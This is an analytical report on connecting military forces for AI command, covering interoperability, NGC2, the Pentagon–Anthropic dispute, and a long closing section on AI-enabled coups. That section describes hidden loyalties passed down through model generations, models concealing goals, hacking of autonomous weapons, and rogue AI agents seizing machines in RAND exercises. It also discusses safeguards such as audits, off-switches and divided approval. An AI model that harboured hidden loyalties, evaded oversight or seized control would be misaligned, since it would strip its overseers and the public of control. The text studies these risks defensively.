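The US Air Force's F-22 and F-35 fighters both come from Lockheed Martin, but their hard-to-detect data links use different radio signals, so the aircraft can't share data directly when they need to stay hidden. In a 2021 test, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had to fly nearby and translate between the two links.

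The Army's and Navy's systems use different encryption keys as well as different radio signals. If an Army drone finds a lorry and a central AI selects a Navy ship to fire at it, the ship may be able to receive the drone's signal, but it can't read the message without the Army's key.

The ship's computer also has to interpret the message correctly. Converting a map grid reference into latitude and longitude is easy, but converting meanings is harder. The drone's software might label vehicles "hostile", "suspect" or "unknown", while the ship's software has only "hostile" and "unknown". If "suspect" is translated as "hostile", the ship may fire at a lorry that nobody has confirmed as an enemy, and if it is translated as "unknown", the ship may ignore a real target.

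Secrecy rules can also stop the message. If the drone and the ship are on networks with different classification levels, the message has to pass through a controlled connection that checks what may cross. Combatant commands and the services told GAO that moving data between classification levels causes some of their longest delays. A label that bars foreigners from seeing a file can be hard to remove, even when officials agree it was too strict.

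Finally, a contractor may own the software interface through which other programs read the drone's data, in which case the government can't freely connect a new program to the drone. GAO also found that the Pentagon had long put the performance of each weapon ahead of its ability to work with others, and had given programme managers too little incentive to use open designs. A manager gets credit for delivering a better radar on time, but the benefit of an open interface may go to another service ten years later.

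### 1,225 interfaces or 50 adapters

Engineers need 1,225 interfaces to connect 50 systems pair by pair (50 × 49 ÷ 2), but only 50 adapters, one per system, if all the systems use a shared standard. With the standard, adding another system takes one more adapter instead of 50 more interfaces.

The shared standard is cheaper, but a mistake in it can affect all 50 systems, whereas a mistake in a pairwise interface affects only two. An intruder who learns the standard will also know the format every system uses, but will still need the right keys and permissions.

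Standards change, and forces seldom update all their equipment at once. If 40 of the 50 systems move to a new version that doesn't work with the old one, 400 of the 1,225 pairs (40 × 10), or about a third, lose contact. Engineers can avoid this by making new adapters support both versions, but they must then maintain the old version for as long as any weapon uses it.

The Pentagon's data platform, Advana, collects data from 437 systems. Connecting every pair of them directly would take 95,266 interfaces, so a central platform greatly reduces the number engineers have to build. But according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the office running Advana had not implemented several required controls on its connections to those systems. An AI commander that took its data from such a platform would be exposed to any weakness in those connections.

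### Future Combat Systems

The US Army tried to buy a connected force all at once with Future Combat Systems, a programme that entered full development in 2003. It was to include new armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors, all joined by one network. The vehicles would be light enough for aircraft to carry to a war quickly, but they would have less armour than a tank, so their crews would rely on the network to find the enemy first.

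The Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion in 2006, and independent estimates went above $200 billion. The expected amount of software nearly tripled to about 95 million lines of code. Defence Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, partly because they didn't reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army then ended the programme after spending about $18 billion to $19 billion.

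A 2012 RAND study commissioned by the Army traced the failure to decisions made at the start. The Army had set very ambitious requirements before it knew whether the technology could meet them, and the plan assumed much better information about the enemy than any network could supply. Engineers were also designing the vehicles, the network and the software at the same time, so a change in one affected the others. The programme depended on new radios from a separate programme that was late.

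The programme shows the danger of making vehicles depend on a network that doesn't yet exist. The Army has since mostly added networks to vehicles it already owns. The network was only one cause of the failure, so the programme doesn't show that connecting an army is impossible.

### Six years of CJADC2

For CJADC2, its concept for connecting the services' networks, the Pentagon let each organisation buy its own systems towards a common aim instead of running one enormous programme. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results between December 2022 and April 2025. Its auditors read planning documents, including classified ones, and interviewed officials from the services, all 11 combatant commands and the team that coordinates CJADC2. This method is good at revealing poor coordination, but it can't measure how well a particular connection works.

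GAO found that, six years into CJADC2, the services were still working largely in isolation. The Air Force, the Army, the Navy and many of the combatant commands each had their own command and control projects. Officials at several commands couldn't say how their work contributed to CJADC2. GAO also found no one working to reduce excessive secrecy, and CJADC2's leaders said that solving this problem was beyond their remit.

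GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress, share lessons from experiments more widely, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, saying that an existing process for managing its investments could provide that framework as it matured. All three recommendations were still open in GAO's records in July 2026, which means that GAO had not confirmed enough action to close them, though the Pentagon may have done some of the work.

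Working separately can be faster. The XVIII Airborne Corps produced 62 software updates in ten months during a deployment, about one every five days. A central programme that had to satisfy every service could hardly have moved so fast. But other units found the corps' method hard to copy because nobody had written it down, and software that suits one corps may not work with another's.

### Sharing data with allies

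Allies also own some of the systems, and the Pentagon can't order them to make changes. CJADC2 is meant to let every approved partner see and act on data from the others' command systems. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025) reported progress in sharing data with allies, but found that the United States still did it through many separate networks.

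The networks are separate because of how the Pentagon protects secrets. Traditionally it controls who can enter a network, so each group of allies with different permissions needs its own. The newer approach tags each piece of data to show who may read it, and software checks each request. One network could then serve many allies, but only if everyone used the same tags, and the Pentagon had no standard for tags on these networks.

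The Air Force was building such a network, SABRE, to give allies shared chat, email, files, voice and video. The DoD Inspector General couldn't judge how far it would meet the Pentagon's goals because the programme had not clearly defined what a finished version had to do. Staff replied that software of this kind has no clear finishing point. That is fair, but the Air Force could still define what the first useful version must do, as the Inspector General recommended.

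The Pentagon addressed one criticism during the evaluation by approving a standard way to assess the risks of such networks. Officials also agreed to define SABRE's first release and to write the tagging standard. Those recommendations were still open when the evaluation came out, and would stay open until officials showed they had done the work.

Allies need data-sharing agreements to connect their systems, however good the technology is. GAO notes that if Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but not with each other, they can't be on the same network. The United States and ten allies make 55 pairs of countries, and a missing agreement between any two can keep them off the same network.

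Tags would also cause a problem for an AI commander that combines information from many files. If it bases an order on 20 files, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being closed to foreigners, the chance that at least one is closed is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A strict rule would then close the order too, so an allied battery couldn't read it. Under a looser rule, the order might reveal a secret, for instance by telling the battery to fire at a headquarters that only a spy could have located.

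### The Army's new network

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the Army's attempt to replace its disconnected systems. It has four layers: the applications soldiers use, a common data layer that the applications draw on, computers and cloud services that store and process the data, and radios and satellite links that carry it. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the fiscal 2026 budget included requests for about $3.3 billion for these layers.

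| Layer | Request for fiscal 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | $215 million | 6% |
| Data | $140 million | 4% |
| Computers and cloud services | $1,211 million | 37% |
| Radios and other links | $1,742 million | 53% |
| **Total** | **$3,308 million** | |

The $3.3 billion covers one year, and the Army had not worked out what the effort would cost over its lifetime. Army officials said equipping the 4th Infantry Division would cost more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the four corps headquarters or the cost of running the network. Armoured divisions will probably cost more than airborne ones.

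The Army tentatively aims to equip all 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal 2032 (September 2032). GAO found no schedule showing which units would receive it each year after 2027. If the Army meets its plans through 2027, it will have equipped three divisions and one corps, leaving 11 units for the next five years. Officials have based some cost figures on equipping two units a year. At that pace the Army would fall one unit short, so the goal is plausible but leaves no room for delay.

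GAO recommended a detailed schedule and an estimate of lifetime costs. The Pentagon agreed and said the Army had already dealt with much of the criticism. According to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026), the Army now has a schedule that names units by year, and it called the problem "no longer a limiting factor". Its cost specialists were still checking the estimate. The schedule depends on Congress providing all the money, and the Army's latest request has risen to nearly $4 billion while lawmakers worry about the cost of the Iran war.

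The Army's answer is convincing on the schedule, if the document is as detailed as the Army says, but less convincing on cost. The early estimate for Future Combat Systems was far too low, but Congress could compare later estimates with it and see the cost rising. Congress can't do the same for NGC2 until the Army has a checked estimate for all of it.

### A security warning and the field exercises

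In September 2025, an internal Army memo rated an early prototype of NGC2, built by a team led by the defence company Anduril, as "very high risk". It warned that the Army couldn't control which users saw which data, see what they did with it or confirm that the software was secure. Reviewers had found 25 serious flaws in the code of one application.

After the memo became public in October, Army officials said the review was meant to find such flaws early and that they had dealt with the most serious ones. Anduril called the memo an outdated picture of the prototype. Both replies are plausible, since engineers can add access controls and activity logs to a prototype within weeks. But Army testers, reporting on an exercise in January and February 2026, still listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities among the tasks for later tests.

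A common data layer makes such flaws more serious. One officer's stolen login to an older, separate system exposes only that system's data, but on a shared network without proper access controls, it might expose the whole division's data. An AI agent with too much access could do similar damage without a stolen login.

The exercise in early 2026 was otherwise encouraging. GAO reports that the testers saw progress in the AI tools, that American and allied units exchanged data, and that the radio links were effective and resilient. However, the exercise did not push those links to full capacity. The testers left for later events a closer look at how the data layer and the cloud behave with poor connections.

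In July 2026, the 4th Infantry Division took the network to the Mojave Desert for the Army's largest test of it so far. Senior leaders called the test a success, though the extreme heat caused problems for some of the hardware. The general commanding one of the units said the system was "ready, but not done", DefenseScoop reports. An earlier Army network had needed stronger, waterproof equipment after trials in mud and dense forest. Such faults are ordinary and fixable, but they usually appear only when soldiers use the equipment in the field.

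Joe Welch, who manages the Army's purchases of command equipment, said that the next units may not get the long preparation that the two test divisions had, because the Army can't interrupt their training for war. He was confident that they could still learn in the time available. I Corps, based in Washington state, was due to receive the first applications in September and hardware in the following months.

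The Army is testing two versions of its command software, Anduril's in the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's in the 25th. Competition gives the Army an alternative if one company fails or raises its prices. But the two divisions may use different software, and the Army is relying on shared data to keep them connected.

### When the supplier sets limits

An armed force that buys its AI from a company depends on the company's terms and on how the company trained the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have been in court over this since March 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

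The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account of the talks from a court filing. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon describes the restrictions more broadly. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't match Anthropic's account of its final offer, so he may have been describing earlier terms.

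The two sides disagree about whether such limits interfere with command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says that the limits concern broad areas of use, and that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon worries that a commander might discover during an operation that the model refuses a lawful task. Amodei's distinction between areas of use and operational decisions is clear for a chatbot that writes reports, but less clear for an AI that directs weapons, because a ban on autonomous weapons would determine which orders the AI could send.

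In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Other federal agencies could still use them. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

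Removing a model can be harder than banning it. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Contractors also have to find out where they use Claude. The National Law Review raises the question, for example, of whether the ban covers an accounting program that contains Claude and only indirectly supports a Pentagon contract.

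Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation because that law applies only to adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the second law by training it to refuse certain tasks, even though the company had meant no harm. The dissenting judge objected that this reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

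The appeals court also relied on Anthropic's ability to send software updates. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The National Law Review warns that the court's reasoning could cover any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Many military software suppliers can do at least one of these.

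Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The ban remains in force in the meantime.

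A supplier's limits would probably delay a government that wants an AI commander, but not stop it permanently. The government could buy another model, though it would have to test the whole system again, or it could train its own. The Pentagon launched Agent Network only three months after it excluded Anthropic. If a model reliably refuses to direct autonomous weapons, it will refuse whether the order comes from a general or an intruder. Meeting the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use would remove that protection in both cases.

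### Which delays would remain

AI could shorten part of the work by writing the code. A hypothetical adapter might take 20 weeks: eight to write the code, four to get documents from the contractor, and eight to test it and obtain security approval. If AI cut the writing to one week, the adapter would still take 13 weeks, about a third less than before. The saving would be larger if the Pentagon owned the documents. AI might also speed up the testing, but somebody would still have to decide whether the adapter should translate "suspect" as "hostile".

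Cheaper code would save little of NGC2's cost, because applications and data make up only 11 per cent of the 2026 request. Most of the rest goes on computers, radios and satellite links. More money could speed up the production and installation of this equipment, but the Army also has to take vehicles away from training to install it.

Common standards would help most with message formats and data tags, where the main obstacle is a lack of agreement. The services answer to the same defence secretary, who could make them adopt a standard and withhold money from programmes that don't comply. The Pentagon has known about this problem for decades, so the delay is due more to priorities than to technology, and a war could change those priorities quickly.

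Some delays will last as long as armed forces keep buying weapons. A tank or ship may serve for forty years, but its software becomes outdated in five. When the last division receives NGC2 in 2032, the first division's equipment will be about six years old. Allies' separate laws, secrecy and mistrust of each other will also keep causing delays that better software cannot remove.

However, a government could start by connecting a central AI only to the weapons that are easiest to direct. If 3,000 drones use the same software, as they might under the Autonomous Warfare Command, one adapter can connect them all. Connecting a few hundred crewed vehicles that use 50 older systems might take 50 adapters. Old and incompatible equipment would therefore delay AI command of the whole force by many years, but might barely delay AI command of a new drone force.

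## Taking control without authority

Software that lets a government direct thousands of drones would also be valuable to someone with no right to command them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to overthrow a government. Coup plotters normally need soldiers, who may refuse to take part. If machines replaced many soldiers, plotters could gain control of the machines instead of persuading people.

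### How plotters could gain control of automated forces

One route is a flawed command structure that gives too much weight to one person's orders. Forethought describes a scenario in which robots replace soldiers and engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand for obedient weapons could sound reasonable, especially in a war. Officers may also dislike weapons that judge whether an order is legal. Codes that verify who sent an order would not prevent this misuse, because the head of state is an authorised sender.

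Another route is a hidden loyalty, where an AI appears to serve the armed forces but obeys someone outside the chain of command. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company most likely to do this. If obedient AI systems had replaced most of the company's engineers, the head could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the AI that later designs or runs weapons. By the time the military inspected a weapon, the loyalty might have been introduced several generations of models earlier. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought accepts that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult today.

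Plotters could also break into weapons that the military has set up properly, disabling some and directing others. For this to produce a coup, fully autonomous weapons would have to be in wide use, and the plotters would need much better hacking tools than anyone else. Forethought thinks a few people could gain such a lead if AI began to speed up AI research and one developer kept its best models to itself. That lead could also result in one developer's AI designing most weapons in a hurry. If it reused the same software, a few flaws could give plotters access to most of them.

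An AI could do any of this for its own ends, without a human plotter. It could also help a human gain power and then take over.

When Forethought published the argument in April 2025, it said that military systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable such a coup. That still seems right for an army of rifles, towed guns and crewed tanks, though less so for a force built around drones. The weakest premise is that the attackers would have a lead in hacking. Defenders with equally good AI can find and repair the same flaws. Forethought wants the people who secure critical systems to get AI with strong hacking skills before anyone releases it more widely. The coup scenarios are invented and don't show how likely such a lead is.

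### What protects a weapon from an intruder

A weapon can check that an order is genuine using a code that the sender's equipment calculates from the message and a secret key. If anyone alters the message, the code no longer matches. The order also carries a number or a time, so the weapon ignores a recorded copy sent later. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of matching. An intruder is more likely to succeed by obtaining a key or getting into a computer that has one.

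Isolation keeps weapons and their control networks off the internet. It is seldom complete, because crews load maps and software, mechanics plug in test equipment, and the weapon's radio receives signals. Centralised AI command makes isolation harder because the AI needs regular contact with the weapons.

When weapons differ in design, a flaw in one type doesn't automatically exist in the others. An intruder then has to find a separate way into each type.

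The Pentagon is also introducing "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, summarised 49 assessments from fiscal 2022 and concluded that even partial zero-trust measures could help, as long as well-trained people were defending the network. The Pentagon wants weapons to meet this standard by 2035, according to Breaking Defense, which also reported in 2025 that officials were developing scorecards for the cybersecurity of weapons.

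AI is becoming better at attacking ordinary computers. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and exploit software flaws on its own. But a weapon may run unusual software, connect only occasionally and reject orders without a valid code, so success on a test network is weak evidence that a model could take control of one.

### What official audits found

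GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had routinely found flaws between 2012 and 2017 that could stop weapons under development from doing their job (Axios, *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems*, 2018). Testers took control of systems with relatively simple tools and largely went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, partly because testers had not examined every programme.

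Repairs were slow too. The Intercept (2018) notes that one programme in GAO's report took months to install software fixes due within three weeks, because engineers had to test each one first. Some weapons stayed in service with flaws the Pentagon already knew about.

By 2021 the Pentagon was doing more cybersecurity testing, but GAO (2021) found that some weapon contracts had contained no cybersecurity requirements when officials signed them, and that officials added vague ones later. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, so a weapon bought under a badly written contract might first reach a unit a decade after signing.

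Radio attacks are a particular concern for weapons that depend on data links. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. This is evidence that an attacker could interfere with operations, but taking control of a weapon would require much more access.

The 2026 assessment shows that some programmes still leave security until late. The Air Force is fitting a new radar to all 76 of its B-52 bombers, which it expects to fly through the 2050s. GAO found that the Air Force planned to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production had begun, although Pentagon guidance recommended running them during development. Testing late leaves less time and money to fix any flaws. The programme also plans to decide on production after very little flight testing. Officials justify this by saying that the radar is a mature design already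 used on some fighters. A mature design is more likely to work, but any security flaw in it may also be present in those fighters.

None of these audits gives the probability that an intruder could seize a particular weapon, so anyone calculating the risk to a whole force has to assume that probability.

### Ten weapon families

Suppose an armed force has ten families of weapons, and an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of gaining control of each. If the ten designs have nothing in common and the chances are independent, the intruder's chance of controlling all ten is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). That chance rises to 30 per cent if all ten depend on one shared component and the intruder has the same 30 per cent chance of breaking into it.

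| Families the intruder controls | Ten separate designs | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97% | 30% |
| At least three | 62% | 30% |
| At least five | 15% | 30% |
| All ten | 0.0006% | 30% |

The intruder controls three families on average, whether the families share a component or have separate designs. With a shared component the intruder gets either every family or none, while with separate designs the intruder usually gets a few. Separate designs therefore make total control about 50,000 times less likely, but they double the chance that the intruder controls at least three families.

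Better security for each weapon does more to prevent partial control. If the intruder's chance against each separate design falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the chance of controlling at least three families drops from 62 to 7 per cent. A shared component could also be safer if engineers concentrated on securing it. If they cut the chance of a break-in to 5 per cent, the intruder's chance of controlling at least three families would also be 5 per cent.

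That still leaves a one-in-20 chance of losing everything. Separate designs can also have small parts in common. If all ten used the same login service, and an intruder had a 2 per cent chance of taking it over, the intruder would be more than 3,000 times as likely to control all ten.

Variety also gives defenders more chances to notice an attack. If they detect 20 per cent of attempted break-ins, an intruder who attacks one shared component goes unnoticed 80 per cent of the time, but one who has to attack ten separate designs goes unnoticed only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). After the first alarm, the defenders can disconnect the weapons that the intruder hasn't reached. But the testers in GAO's 2018 report were seldom noticed, so 20 per cent may be optimistic.

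### Whether part of a force is enough

If an intruder can often get three families out of ten, the danger depends on what the intruder could do with those three. Forethought argues that a fraction of the force might be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other troops from intervening.

Davidson explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement begins to look true. Davidson thinks a tenth of the force could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing, but he accepts that a third would lose to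 two thirds who knew they were united.

Ten brigade commanders might all oppose a coup, but each will act only if sure that two others will too. If they can't reach each other, all ten may stay in their barracks, but if three can talk, those three can move, and the other seven then have reason to join. Whether commanders can communicate could therefore matter more than how many weapons the plotters hold.

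Seized machines are also less persuasive than a rebel battalion. When a battalion surrounds a parliament, other soldiers can see that its officers have joined the plot, whereas drones over the parliament show only that somebody controls them. Once the drones' operators reported losing control, most commanders would probably treat this as an attack. A president who used a flawed command structure would be more convincing, because the operators would have no loss of control to report and the orders would look official.

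Plotters could also try to deceive the rest of the force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel take advice from the same AI. The plotters hack it so that it tells all these personnel at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The deception would work best if officers had stopped checking such claims with people they knew.

Seized weapons also need supplies. In the invented drone brigade, 975 drones were armed and charged at any moment. If an intruder seized three of the ten families, and those three made up 30 per cent of the ready drones, it would have about 290. Keeping 50 in the air at a time, with half an hour of flight each, would use them up in about three hours. After that the intruder would need the ground crews, who could refuse to help. Armed robots on the ground might last longer, since a machine guarding a door uses little power, but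 they too would eventually need charging and repair.

The rest of society can also refuse to cooperate. Davidson described a military coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. He told AXRP that powerful AI might weaken this check by replacing the people who wouldn't cooperate. That would take machines able to run supply depots, workshops and government offices, a much bigger change than automating weapons. If an armed force automated its drones long before its supply system, this check would remain for a while.

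The historical record also supports the claim less than it first appears to. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but the data it uses, from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, show about as many failures. The successful battalions also had their own officers, mechanics and supplies. A few hundred seized drones could kill a country's leaders or cripple its air defence for an evening, which might be all a foreign enemy wanted. But to govern the country afterwards, plotters would need most of the rest of the armed forces to stand aside for days or weeks.

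### RAND's robot-insurgency exercises

A government facing seized machines might not know at first who had seized them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND put people in this position. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

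The participants in the exercise first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Their motives were unknown.

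Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four exercises, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

| Exercise | Government officials | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first days might have ruined the better response. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

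Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy machines that could become dangerous, as a form of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed this did not resolve the disagreement, but both wanted the government to have its public messages ready.

All four groups doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines. It would first need to know which machines existed and where they were, then get help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines, since an intruder might disable a software switch. Participants in two groups worried that putting shutdown switches in so many products could harm security and civil rights.

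The exercises are better evidence about how officials would respond than about whether such an attack could happen. Participants were told that the AI had spread everywhere, which made an effective response look nearly impossible. The machines in the scenario were also mostly civilian. An armed force has better records of its drones and can order its crews to remove the batteries, so it should find a selective shutdown easier.

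### Keeping robots out of critical places

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND would allow simple robots, such as vacuum cleaners, in most homes and offices, with extra rules in sensitive places such as military bases. They would ban robots from exceptionally critical sites, such as military command centres and the Oval Office, because the danger of spying and sabotage there far outweighs the small saving in labour. The ban is sensible for a command centre, because the people who could organise resistance to a coup would work there.

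For other places, Vermeer and colleagues suggest some rules. A mobile robot could accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers and take software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. It could carry a receiver for a shutdown signal. Designers could also leave out any ability the robot doesn't need, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do less harm than a hacked humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable robots are both the most useful and the most dangerous, so almost any broad restriction has an economic cost.

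These rules would be harder to apply to weapons. A drone unit at the front may need new software the day after an enemy changes its jamming, and having to install it by cable at an approved station could cause delays. Removing unnecessary abilities would be easier. A supply drone, for instance, doesn't need a weapon release.

### Dividing control of military AI

Forethought wants armed forces to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no supplier could stage a coup by tampering with its own products. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because if five drone makers relied on the same model, any hidden loyalty in it could end up in all their drones.

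The number of suppliers needed depends on how much of the force is enough for a coup. With two equal suppliers, each could still subvert half the weapons. If a tenth is enough, as Davidson suggests, each supplier's share would have to be below a tenth, which would take at least 11 suppliers. No armed force is likely to pay for that many. Two or three suppliers would still help if the remaining weapons and soldiers were ready to stop the seized weapons.

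Each extra supplier adds another system to test, repair and teach people to use. Interoperability need not suffer much, because weapons can use the same message format without running the same code. If two companies write separate software for the same standard, a mistake in one company's code affects only that company's weapons. But armed forces that want to save money will be tempted to share the code as well.

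Another proposal is to divide the authority to give orders. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would have to go through human subordinates to use them all. Alternatively, one large group could act together, but only after several officials approved its orders. Forethought suggests that a bigger change of aim might need more approvals and that a court might have a veto.

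Suppose each official is reachable 95 per cent of the time and would approve an unlawful order 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If three specific officials must all agree, an unlawful order passes once in 1,000 attempts, but all three are available for only 86 per cent of lawful orders. If any three out of five can approve, at least three are available 99.9 per cent of the time, and an unlawful order passes slightly less than 1 per cent of the time. Choosing three from a larger group keeps most of the protection without making the force unusable. But a president who can dismiss all five officials and appoint loyal replacements would remove most of that protection.

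Approval also takes time. An armed force could reduce the delay by asking officials to approve a mission, an area and a time limit instead of each shot. Weapons that only shoot down incoming missiles could be exempt, because they must fire within seconds and are less useful for seizing a parliament.

Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, controlled by people and independent of the weapons' AI. It would let a government stop a coup by its own machines. But an intruder who took control of the switch could disarm the whole force just before an invasion, so the switch would need at least as much protection as the weapons.

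Auditors could look for hidden loyalties before a model is used in a weapon. Forethought wants independent auditors to be able to inspect the model's internals, its training data and the code that trained it. Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and regularly check the model against it, which would reveal later tampering. This check wouldn't reveal a loyalty already in the model when training ended, so auditors would still need to examine the training.

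The Pentagon's own testers are poorly placed to take on such work. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against threats such as AI and cyberattacks. The testing office had 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025. According to Legis1, GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts had limited the office's capacity to oversee their tests. Outsiders have also found it harder to check the office's work since it removed public links to 25 years of its annual reports, as the watchdog group POGO has documented.

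Requiring auditors to examine every update would delay urgent repairs, much as testing delayed the software fixes described in GAO's 2018 report. An armed force could install small repairs at once and audit them afterwards, reserving the full examination for changes to the AI model. An insider might then disguise a harmful change as a small repair, so a second engineer would at least have to read each repair before installation.

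A leader planning a coup could also try to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought argues that some would be hard to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic has since weakened that argument by showing that a government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. A limit in one company's contract therefore protects the public only if its competitors insist on the same limit.
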